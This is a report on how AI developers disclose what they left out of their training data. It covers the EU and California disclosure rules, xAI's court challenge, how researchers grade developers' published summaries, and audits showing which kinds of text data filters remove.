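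### What, why and who under the two laws

Neither law requires developers to list what they left out. The table shows the nearest requirements in each:

| Question | EU public summary | California statement |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer leave out? | Measures on opt-outs and illegal content; the general approach to selecting parts of large public datasets | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data |
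| Why? | No field for the reasons behind a filter | The purpose of any cleaning or modification |
| Who decided? | The developer's name and contact details | The sources or owners of the datasets, but not the people who chose or filtered them |

Readers can still infer some large exclusions from either document. If a developer leaves the EU form's video box empty, it is stating that it used no video. A final collection date of March 2026 rules out anything newer, and a description of crawler behaviour might show that the developer avoided paywalled sites. These inferences work only for whole categories of data. A single site's absence from the list doesn't show that it was excluded, because it could be in Common Crawl or among the 90% of crawled domains that a large developer need not list.

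Both laws call for less information about who decided what to leave out than the 2018 datasheet does. A developer can complete the document required by either law without mentioning the team that set a threshold, the contractor that recruited raters or the lawyer who ruled out a source. Developers may add these details, and almost every section of the EU form has an optional box for extra comments.

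### xAI's case against California

The most serious legal challenge to these duties comes from xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January, xAI filed *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continues.

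xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It argues that a rival that learned of a source it lacked would immediately try to acquire it. Two developers of legal models might both use the courts' own websites, for example, while only one has thought of a less obvious collection of cases. As for cleaning, xAI argues that its methods reveal "what data xAI believes best improves its model's capabilities". Trade secrets are a form of property in US law, so the company contends that California cannot force it to publish them without paying compensation. It adds that it began investing in its data in 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill.

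The argument has some force for exact filters, because any competitor can now read the topic weights that Ai2 found by experiment without repeating the work. But AB 2013 does not require developers to publish weights or thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI points out that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions, such as a recipe, than for general information that reveals little. Similarly, Popular AI reports that California's lawyers argue on appeal that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what to collect.

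Opponents also question whether the information is xAI's to protect. The Center for AI and Digital Policy objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted material it obtained from other people. This objection is stronger against withholding data sources than against withholding filtering methods. An artist has an obvious interest in knowing that a developer took their drawing, but the developer devised its own method of filtering drawings.

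xAI's second claim concerns free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a decision not to speak, and xAI argues that this includes a decision not to publish facts about its products. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and fits that interest closely. The company also sees an attempt to influence what Grok tells people. Supporters of the bill hoped that disclosure would expose biased data, and xAI argues that a state with that aim is putting pressure on developers' choice of data and, through it, on their models' views.

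xAI argues that consumers care how well a model performs and learn more from published test results than from a list of datasets. That is probably true for someone choosing a chatbot, but test results don't show whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues observed that nobody can establish this by questioning the model either.

In Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups supports California. The coalition compares the law to an ingredient label and argues that courts should apply the lenient test they use when a state requires businesses to publish plain facts about their products. It notes that artists care whether developers pay for the work they train on, and that parents care whether a chatbot's training data are known to contain images of child abuse. The Knight Institute,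 a free-speech organisation, also supports California, arguing that accurate information about AI systems helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. The Open Markets Institute warns that if xAI wins, AI companies could use the First Amendment to withhold basic facts, which would make them much harder to govern.

The comparison with food labels works less well for exclusions. An ingredient list is normally complete, so a shopper with a nut allergy can trust that a product was made without nuts if the label doesn't list them. Readers can infer very little when a high-level summary of training data doesn't mention a source, because the summary is incomplete.

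xAI calls AB 2013 too vague to obey. The law does not define "dataset", and the company says it cannot tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. It warns that developers might respond by dropping datasets they fear California would consider biased. The disclosure law would then cause exclusions, which developers could describe as ordinary cleaning. xAI does not report having dropped any datasets for this reason.

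Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction against California's training data disclosure law on 4 March 2026. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but an injunction requires a likelihood. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Popular AI reports that he considered the required disclosures to be probably commercial speech, which receives weaker protection, and applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny.

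xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. The statute gives no clear answer, because it introduces the twelve items as a minimum. By 28 November the court had not ruled, and the duty to publish remains in force. Its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the constitutional questions will remain open.

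In defending the law, California's lawyers emphasise that it requires only high-level descriptions. The more general the statements the state accepts, the easier the law is to defend, but the less readers can learn from them about filters.

### Lists of individual works

Many creators want to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular book, song or picture. In 2023, news organisations including the Associated Press and Gannett called on regulators to require transparency about the makeup of all training sets. According to Popular AI, AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator who wonders whether Grok was trained on their work may find only the name of a source and a collection period to check.

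The British government has faced the same demand, known in the UK as input transparency. In December 2024 it proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected, along with some disclosure of the works used. The House of Lords voted repeatedly in 2025 to add a disclosure duty to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, but the government used its Commons majority to remove it. The final Act instead required ministers to report on the subject.

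A California bill, AB 412, would go further than AB 2013 by requiring developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes it. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, Mullin (2025) argued for the EFF that the bill threatened small developers, and welcomed the legislature's decision to postpone it until the following year. When legislators took it up again, Mullin repeated the objection in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), calling compliance practically impossible because the information often does not exist and nobody could realistically obtain it.

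Identifying copyright owners is difficult because copyright arises automatically when someone writes or draws something original, and no complete register of works and owners exists. The text on the dahlia page might belong to the shop's owner, a freelance writer or a supplier of tubers, and a crawler cannot determine which.

Even if a developer cannot name every owner, it can publish a list of the documents it trained on, as Ai2 has shown. Creators usually know where their work appears online, so they could search an index of web addresses without the developer having to establish who owns what. Copies on other people's sites would be harder to find.

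Developers sometimes choose not to keep records. An article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in its analysis of AB 2013, cites a finding that many companies avoid documenting their training data even internally, for fear of discovering personal information or copyrighted material. Where companies avoid documentation for this reason, a legal duty to keep records from the start would make future disclosure more feasible, but it could not recover what developers did not record about models they have already built.

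## What developers' published summaries say and how researchers grade them

Most of the largest developers have completed the EU form for at least some of their models, so readers can see how much each chose to reveal. OpenAI completed its form for GPT-6 Astra a month after the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules, and its answers are fairly typical of big companies.

### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

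OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) runs to seven pages and bears the date 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market. OpenAI ticks the highest size band for text, images, audio and video. It mentions exclusions in several different fields, which the table brings together:

| What OpenAI leaves out or reduces | Reason it gives | Whose judgement it cites |
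|---|---|---|
| Pages whose robots.txt file refuses GPTBot | Respect for reserved rights | The site's |
| Pages behind paywalls, captchas or passwords | None | Nobody's |
| Certain sites on a US government piracy list | Persistent and repeated copyright infringement | The US Trade Representative's, in part |
| Illegal content | EU law | Nobody's |
| Personal information | None beyond the aim of reducing it | Nobody's |
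| Interactions of users who opted out | Users' settings and requests, and OpenAI's policies | The user's |
| Duplicates | None | Nobody's |
| Material that fails filters for quality and safety | "Quality" and "safety" | Nobody's |

The filters in the last row probably removed most of what OpenAI discarded, as similar filters did for Olmo 3. OpenAI gives no figure, threshold or example for them, and it doesn't define "quality" or "safety". A safety filter might remove pornography, instructions for making weapons, or only computer viruses. Such general wording probably satisfies both the EU and the California rules.

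OpenAI does not mention some common reasons for leaving data out, such as computing cost and commercial interest. It also does not mention keeping certain benchmark questions out of training, though it presumably does so, as other developers do.

OpenAI is more forthcoming about opt-outs. It says it designed GPTBot to obey robots.txt, including instructions that forbid training. When it uses public web datasets, it also looks for refusals of GPTBot, "where those signals are available". This check is useful because a site may have blocked GPTBot but allowed Common Crawl. OpenAI does not explain how it treats sites without a signal, and for Apertus that choice affected most of a large dataset. The owner of the garden shop also cannot tell whether OpenAI treats Shoptet's general ban on AI training as an instruction to GPTBot.

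The piracy list, the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets, is the easiest item to look up because it is public. OpenAI uses it only as "a signal" when deciding which sites to exclude, so the training data could still include a listed site. It could also include a pirate library that was never listed, unless another filter caught it.

OpenAI names nobody who chose or designed a filter. The only body it identifies as responsible is OpenAI Ireland Ltd. It does not name its data partners, its vendors or the "experienced professionals" who helped it create examples of office work. It also does not mention people who rate or compare answers, although the Commission expects developers to describe human feedback.

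Several other answers are less specific than the Commission's questions. The Commission asks developers to list the main domains they crawled, but OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". When asked whether it has licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI ticks "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No" and explains that its partnerships may include access to non-public archives.

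OpenAI reports that its crawled data date from about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company launched in December 2015, so some of the pages presumably come from an older crawl by someone else. OpenAI names only GPTBot as a crawler, so readers cannot find out who collected those pages or which refusals to be crawled the earlier crawler obeyed.

On user data, OpenAI ticks "No" for training on people's interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself and "Yes" for interactions with its other services and products. The "No" probably excludes very little, because the public had not yet used the model when OpenAI trained it, and OpenAI seems to count conversations with earlier models in ChatGPT under its other products. It says it "may use" the interactions of individuals who use products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to their settings and its own policies. The word "individuals" suggests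 that business customers' data stay out, but OpenAI refers readers to a help page for the rules. It does not report how many users opted out, how it chose among the remaining conversations or which subjects it dropped.

### Answers from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Apertus

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a more definite exclusion than anything in OpenAI's form. Anthropic writes "Not applicable" beside audio and video, meaning it trained the model on neither. But it also reports that speech-to-text models produced some of its synthetic data, so some of the training text probably began as speech. OpenAI ticks the audio box and notes that it represented its recordings partly through transcripts. The two companies may therefore have handled some recordings similarly but reported them in different parts of the form.

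Anthropic writes much less about filters than OpenAI does. It does not mention removing duplicates, personal information or low-quality text, though it is hard to believe that it trained a leading model on a raw crawl. The difference between the two forms could mean that OpenAI filters for privacy and Anthropic does not, but it could equally reflect what each company chose to write.

Anthropic says that its crawler, ClaudeBot, respects robots.txt "where appropriate", but doesn't explain when that would not be appropriate. It also used Common Crawl, but describes no check for opt-outs in that archive. It answers the questions on user data more plainly than OpenAI does, ticking "Yes" to both and saying that it may train on chats and coding sessions if the user has sent feedback or otherwise agreed. It also lists its own employees' use of unreleased models as a source of data.

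Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and seven related models. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but the first version of the summary is dated 2 July 2026. Google names no public datasets. In the fields for public datasets and for domains, it refers to educational, government, legal and research sectors.

Google is more specific about harmful material, however. Where OpenAI writes only "safety", Google mentions child sexual abuse material as well as pornographic and violent content, much of which is lawful, so readers learn about a choice Google made. But Google says only that its process "may" involve filtering such content. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has a nearly identical sentence, which states that the process does involve this filtering, "on a case-by-case basis". Readers can't tell from either version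 whether Google removed all the pornography it found or only some of it, or in which cases.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports a more serious gap at xAI, whose summary for Grok described no measures in the section on illegal content, not even against child sexual abuse material. xAI may have removed such material anyway, but the summary gives a concerned parent no statement to hold the company to.

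In its summary for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) uses the same form to disclose much more. It says that it filtered the large public datasets again, names the techniques it carried over from the first version and links to the code. It also says that, in two image datasets, it kept sources for which it had no robots.txt file, a point OpenAI leaves open.

The Apertus project has also partly explained what it means by "quality". Slides from the Swiss supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), list spam and "non-human text" as examples of low-quality data. This description is still loose, but it is specific enough for a reader to start to challenge it.

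### How the AI Accountability Lab grades a summary

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for these summaries and gives each one two grades, from A+ to F. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, and Mozilla funded the work. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade combines accessibility, or how easily people can find and navigate the document, with how well its intended readers can understand it.

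To reach these grades, the team broke the form into 242 small questions, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives contact details. The evaluator awards 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for an insufficient one, then weights the score by the question's importance. The evaluator excludes questions that do not apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data loses no points for not describing any. Optional fields count as if they were compulsory, which rewards developers that volunteer information.

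Exclusions make up a small part of the result because few of the questions cover them. Only 17 of the 242 questions concern data processing, the part of the form on opt-outs and illegal content, compared with 54 on general information and 30 on the document itself, such as whether it links to other versions. Some of the 46 questions on crawling also concern exclusions, but no grade measures how well a developer explains its filters.

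The overall scores also don't quite match the method Blankvoort and colleagues describe, which is to average the scores of the eight sections. In AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), the section scores for an earlier OpenAI model average about 71% for transparency and 58% for usefulness, but the published totals are 67.59% and 47.52%. The Lab may instead be pooling all the weighted questions, which would give longer sections more weight. The difference is large enough to affect a grade, so small gaps between developers probably mean little.

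The same page shows how a vague account of exclusions can score well. GPT-5.5's section on data processing received 90% for transparency, even though the evaluators noted that OpenAI wrote only that its measures against illegal content "may" include certain techniques. The section on public datasets received 50% for transparency and 8% for usefulness, mainly because OpenAI listed only Common Crawl. A section can also score high when few questions apply to it, even if readers learn almost nothing from it. The section on private datasets received 100% for usefulness but 0% for clarity.

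The evaluators define "correctness" as information that is "accurate, validated, and reliable", but they work from the document and cannot inspect the training data. The faults they list under correctness for GPT-5.5 include a slightly wrong date format and the lack of an exact end date for data collection. A developer could earn full marks for a false statement about its training data if the statement was detailed and correctly formatted.

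### From five summaries to eighty

The first search, in January 2026, turned up very little. The team tried search engines, AI search tools, model pages, legal pages and technical reports, and found no summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had reached a similar result in December, noting that OpenAI and Google had offered only brief descriptions in their model cards. Blankvoort and colleagues found four labelled summaries and one unlabelled file from Microsoft with a similar structure:

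| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI, which makes image models | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

Microsoft's file left out the section on user data. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant the file as its legal summary, but thought people looking for one would take it that way.

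One researcher scored each document, and a second reviewed the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they had scored the documents separately. The paper also acknowledges that the team had not yet tested the questions or their weights with developers, rightsholders or regulators.

By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the Lab had found 39 summaries and judged another 20 to be missing. The summaries averaged around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Their faults were similar across developers. Most developers named Common Crawl but did not say which of its dated releases they had used, so nobody could compare the original pages with the developer's description. None listed the websites it had crawled. Mistral did not identify its crawler, so site owners could not block it by name.

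The latest version of the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, from early December 2026, has 80 summaries. The Lab has graded 64 and is working on the other 16. It now includes all six of the companies that had nothing to show in January, and several Chinese developers besides MiniMax, the only one with a summary in August. A selection of the grades:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
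|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Aleph Alpha | Kolibri-1 | A+ | C+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Adobe | Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
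| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* grades developers' published summaries for transparency and usefulness. Small European groups earned every A or A+ for transparency. Pleias, a French company that trains small models, scored highest, with 97% on both scales. NVIDIA did best among the large companies, with a B. All 17 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness.

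Size is only part of the explanation. A developer that trains on a few public datasets can fill in the form easily, while one with thousands of sources has more to describe and probably more to protect. Bria is the clearest example. It trained Bria 3.2 only on licensed data and received 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections, losing points only on general information and on the document itself. It had very little to disclose in most of those six. Its answers are still useful to a reader interested in exclusions. By stating that it used no public datasets and no crawled pages, Bria rules out more than most developers do in several pages of description.

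The grades are less informative about how serious an omission is. Grok 4.5 has a C for usefulness, better than any usefulness grade OpenAI or Anthropic received, even though the Lab found a gap in xAI's account of illegal content. Unless xAI has since filled that gap, its other answers made up for missing information that many people would consider most important.

### Missing summaries and developers' replies

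The Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but for which it could not find one. They include six older Claude models, OpenAI's Sora 2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 14 models from Google. The Lab calls this analysis preliminary, and some entries depend on how one reads the rules. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite appears to be on the list, but Google names it as part of the Gemini 3 Pro family, which Google's single summary covers. OpenAI similarly says its answers for GPT-6 Astra apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

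The Lab accepts that a developer need not write a new summary for a model that closely follows an earlier one, but objects that models in a family can differ in ways that matter. In its summary, Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro and says it may update models later, so a reader cannot tell which newer material went into Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries, which often show differences within a family.

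Some of the missing documents may just be hard to find. The Lab came across several by accident, on pages separate from those for the models they described. OpenAI links to its summaries from a help page titled *EU AI Act*, which also covers banned uses of AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office host every summary on one site. This would show which summaries exist, though it would not improve the answers in them.

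Developers have said little in public about the grades. In January, Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four groups behind the labelled summaries, but only the Apertus team had replied by the time the researchers wrote their paper. The team accepted the faults they had found and promised to take them into account in its next summary. That summary, for Apertus 1.5, again received an A+ for usefulness, but its transparency grade was B+, down from A. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the law required, while Mistral did not respond.

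OpenAI now says on its help page that it publishes summaries in accordance with its obligations, and offers a form for complaints about its compliance with the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice. The AI Office decides whether summaries like these meet the obligation. According to the Lab, which cites Euractiv, the Office is investigating.

The AI Accountability Lab wants more detail even from the best summaries. In comments on one highly graded document, it suggests replacing "public text-only data derived mainly from web documents" with named categories such as educational web pages and code. That would help readers see what the developer included, but neither the comments nor the form would prompt the developer to say what it had left out.

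### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate project that researchers from Stanford and other universities began in 2023, includes direct questions about filters. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators that range from training data to the effects of the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 companies. This third edition, from December 2025, appears to be the latest.

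Three of its indicators concern data processing, and they come closer to the questions of what a developer excluded and why than anything in the EU form:

- the methods the developer uses to turn the data it acquired into the data it trains on
- the main purpose of each method
- how the developer carries out each method.

IBM earned every point available for data, computing power and other resources for its Granite 3.3 model, so it met all three indicators. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of those points. Anthropic earned at most three, all for data acquisition, so it must have received nothing for data processing. Wan and colleagues scored Claude 4 and models of a similar age before these companies published EU summaries, but OpenAI's newer summary would probably fail the second and third indicators because it mentions removing duplicates without giving a purpose and explains none of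 its filters.

Another indicator in the index bears on who decided what to leave out. A company earns the point by publishing a chart of how the employees who develop and release its main model are organised, and only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer did. Such a chart would not identify the person who set a threshold, but it would show an outsider which department to ask.

The 13 companies met, on average, 31% of the 12 indicators on how they acquired training data and 15% of the five on the data's size, languages, subjects, availability and reproducibility. Eight companies met none of those five. Only IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data.

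The average score across all 100 indicators was about 41 in 2025, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points from 2024 to 2025, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

The fall from 58 to 41 probably reflects some increase in secrecy, but the researchers changed the test between the two editions. They introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the rest stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that scored lowest. Wan and colleagues do identify direct reversals. For example, AI21 Labs no longer publishes the computing power it used for training, even though it came third overall.

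Scores also depend on how much work a company puts in. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% the year before. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. All 13 companies could then respond, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average as they corrected or added information.

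Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA were among the companies that declined to take part. One company said that it did not consider itself an AI developer, another that such transparency did not suit a company with business customers, and a third that its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues do not say which company gave which reason. The reason about business customers is hard to reconcile with the results, because the three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

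A developer can earn a point on the index without disclosing the information itself if it explains that a supplier holds the information, names that supplier and, usually, makes clear that a contract forbids disclosure. This is reasonable, since an explained refusal is more useful than silence. But like the Lab's grades, the scores measure what companies state, and the researchers did not inspect the training data to check whether those statements were true.

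The two projects can also give very different impressions of the same company. IBM has the best score in the index and told the index's researchers the most about its filters, but the Lab has found no EU summary from it and lists four of its newer Granite models among those with missing summaries. IBM may have described the data for those models elsewhere.

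## What audits of web datasets show that filters removed

Researchers who audit an open dataset can measure what its filters did instead of relying on the developer's account. They take text from before a filter was applied, run the filter or a close copy of it, and compare the input with the output. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues counted how many documents each filter removed. Auditors also examine what the removed documents were about and who wrote them.

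Web pages rarely say who wrote them, so auditors infer authorship from indirect evidence such as dialect, a school's postcode or the country where a site is hosted, and errors in these inferences affect the results. The best-known audits date from 2021 to 2024 and mostly test even older filters. Audits from 2025 and 2026 cover newer datasets, but most address narrower questions.

### The word blocklist in C4

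Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from English web text in Common Crawl's April 2019 release. One of their filters removed every page containing a word from a public list of "bad" words. The list's makers had created it to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, built versions of C4 with and without this rule:

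| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages with no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, probably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among identity terms, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed pages. The team read a sample of these pages and judged most to be offensive or sexual, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither, including some about same-sex marriage.

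The audit found that the blocklist removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it labelled white-aligned English.

A later study, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), used the same classifier on C4, and its counts imply a similar removal rate for African American English, about 37%. But when three native speakers read some of the documents, they found features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts the classifier had given a probability of 50% to 60%, and in 23% of those above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and names of rap artists. The blocklist clearly removes the two sets of pages at different rates, but the 42% is not a reliable estimate of how much African American writing it removed.

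### How a taste becomes a threshold

Anyone can read a blocklist. A quality classifier is harder to inspect because it learns its preferences from examples.

Suppose a developer wants text like that in Wikipedia, books and news articles. It labels samples from those sources "good" and random web pages "bad", then trains a classifier to tell them apart. A simple classifier gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more typical of the good samples and negative if it is more typical of the bad ones. To score a new page, it adds the weights to get a total, *s*, and converts this into a number between 0 and 1:

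score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In an example with invented weights, the garden shop's page on dahlias gains 1.2 from words such as "tuber", "frost" and "species" and loses 2.0 from "basket", "delivery" and "your". The total is −0.8, so the page scores 0.31, whether or not its advice is correct. If an encyclopedia printed the same advice without the shop's words, the total would be 1.2 and the score 0.77.

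The developer must then choose a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps the encyclopedia's version and removes the shop's, while a cutoff of 0.25 keeps both. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists 0.25 as the cutoff for one classifier behind the open dataset RedPajama. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI instead used scores to set each page's chance of selection, so a low-scoring page could still get in.

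In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description. Their good examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their bad examples were random pages from Common Crawl. The classifier distinguished the two with 91.7% accuracy. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, whose locations they could match to census data.

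Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas, but each of these effects was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one point on a 100-point scale, and all the school and area characteristics together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered much more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about five points lower. The comparison of schools did not control for subject, so part of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what students chose to write about.

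Gururangan and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with other measures of quality. They found no significant difference in score between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites. For essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction. The classifier had learned to recognise certain subjects and styles, and OpenAI's choice of reference texts determined which ones.

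### What filters do to different kinds of website

School newspapers are a narrow test, so Lucy and colleagues studied a wider range of websites. They found 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, used those pages to identify the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site.

For most of the classifiers, the team simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a filter that affected all groups equally would remove 10% of each group's pages. A classifier trained on Wikipedia removed 22% of pages from sites about cleaning and similar services. A classifier modelled on the one used for GPT-3 removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites.

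The simple rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, which cover length, repetition, symbols and common English words, removed 40% of pages from sites in a group typified by the words "online" and "store", and 19% of pages from legal sites. A page from an online store would therefore be about twice as likely to be removed as one from a law firm, perhaps because shop pages contain many product names and few full sentences.

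The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores, but pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on quality.

Filters meant to keep English pages disproportionately removed pages from Asia, even after the team accounted for the pages' subjects. One filter removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed languages, and others were in English but contained names that caused the software to misclassify them. The cutoff score also affects which pages are removed. Meta's first LLaMA model and the RefinedWeb dataset used the same language classifier, but the minimum score was 0.5 for LLaMA and 0.65 for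 RefinedWeb, so a page that scored 0.6 would pass only LLaMA's filter.

### An image filter with an undisclosed source

Datasets for image models pair pictures with captions, and many captions on the web are useless. DataComp, an open project for comparing ways to filter such data, offers a pool of 12.8 billion pairs called CommonPool. DataComp's standard filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image, and keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores.

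In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) reran this filter on a sample of 12.8 million image-caption pairs. The filter kept 48% of pairs with English captions. It kept pairs with words such as "gay" or "transgender" in the caption less often than pairs with other identity terms. Among about 11,000 images in which software found a single face, the software labelled 42% more as male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards.

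Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that a filter removes more of what was already scarce. The pattern does not hold for every group. By one of their methods, the filter kept images associated with Black people at a higher rate than the far more common images associated with white people. The team also notes that pictures of some groups may come disproportionately from sites with good captions, so differences in pass rates don't prove that CLIP reacts to the people shown.

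DataComp's developers chose the 30% level because it gave good results on their benchmarks. The scores came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs that it has never released. Anyone can rerun the filter and see which pictures it drops, but nobody outside OpenAI can trace those results back to CLIP's training data. LAION also filtered with CLIP when it built LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

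### Newer datasets

Deas and colleagues extended the work on dialect to 12 open datasets, including several that developers still use. The shares below come from the classifier whose errors they documented, so comparisons between datasets are more useful than the exact levels:

| Dataset | Documents classified as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
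| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is lightly filtered and FineWeb-Edu heavily filtered. FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, so the rows for those two datasets come closest to a before-and-after comparison. The share in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb.

The team also tested 16 automated filters on RedPajama-v2 and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than white mainstream English. The African American Language texts were shorter on average, which may explain part of the difference, since many filters favour long documents. Two of the three exceptions were trained using Wikipedia, which is surprising because its writing is so formal.

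Keeping more of these documents would not necessarily represent the dialect well. The native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found its features were probably not written by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts that imitated the dialect to sell things.

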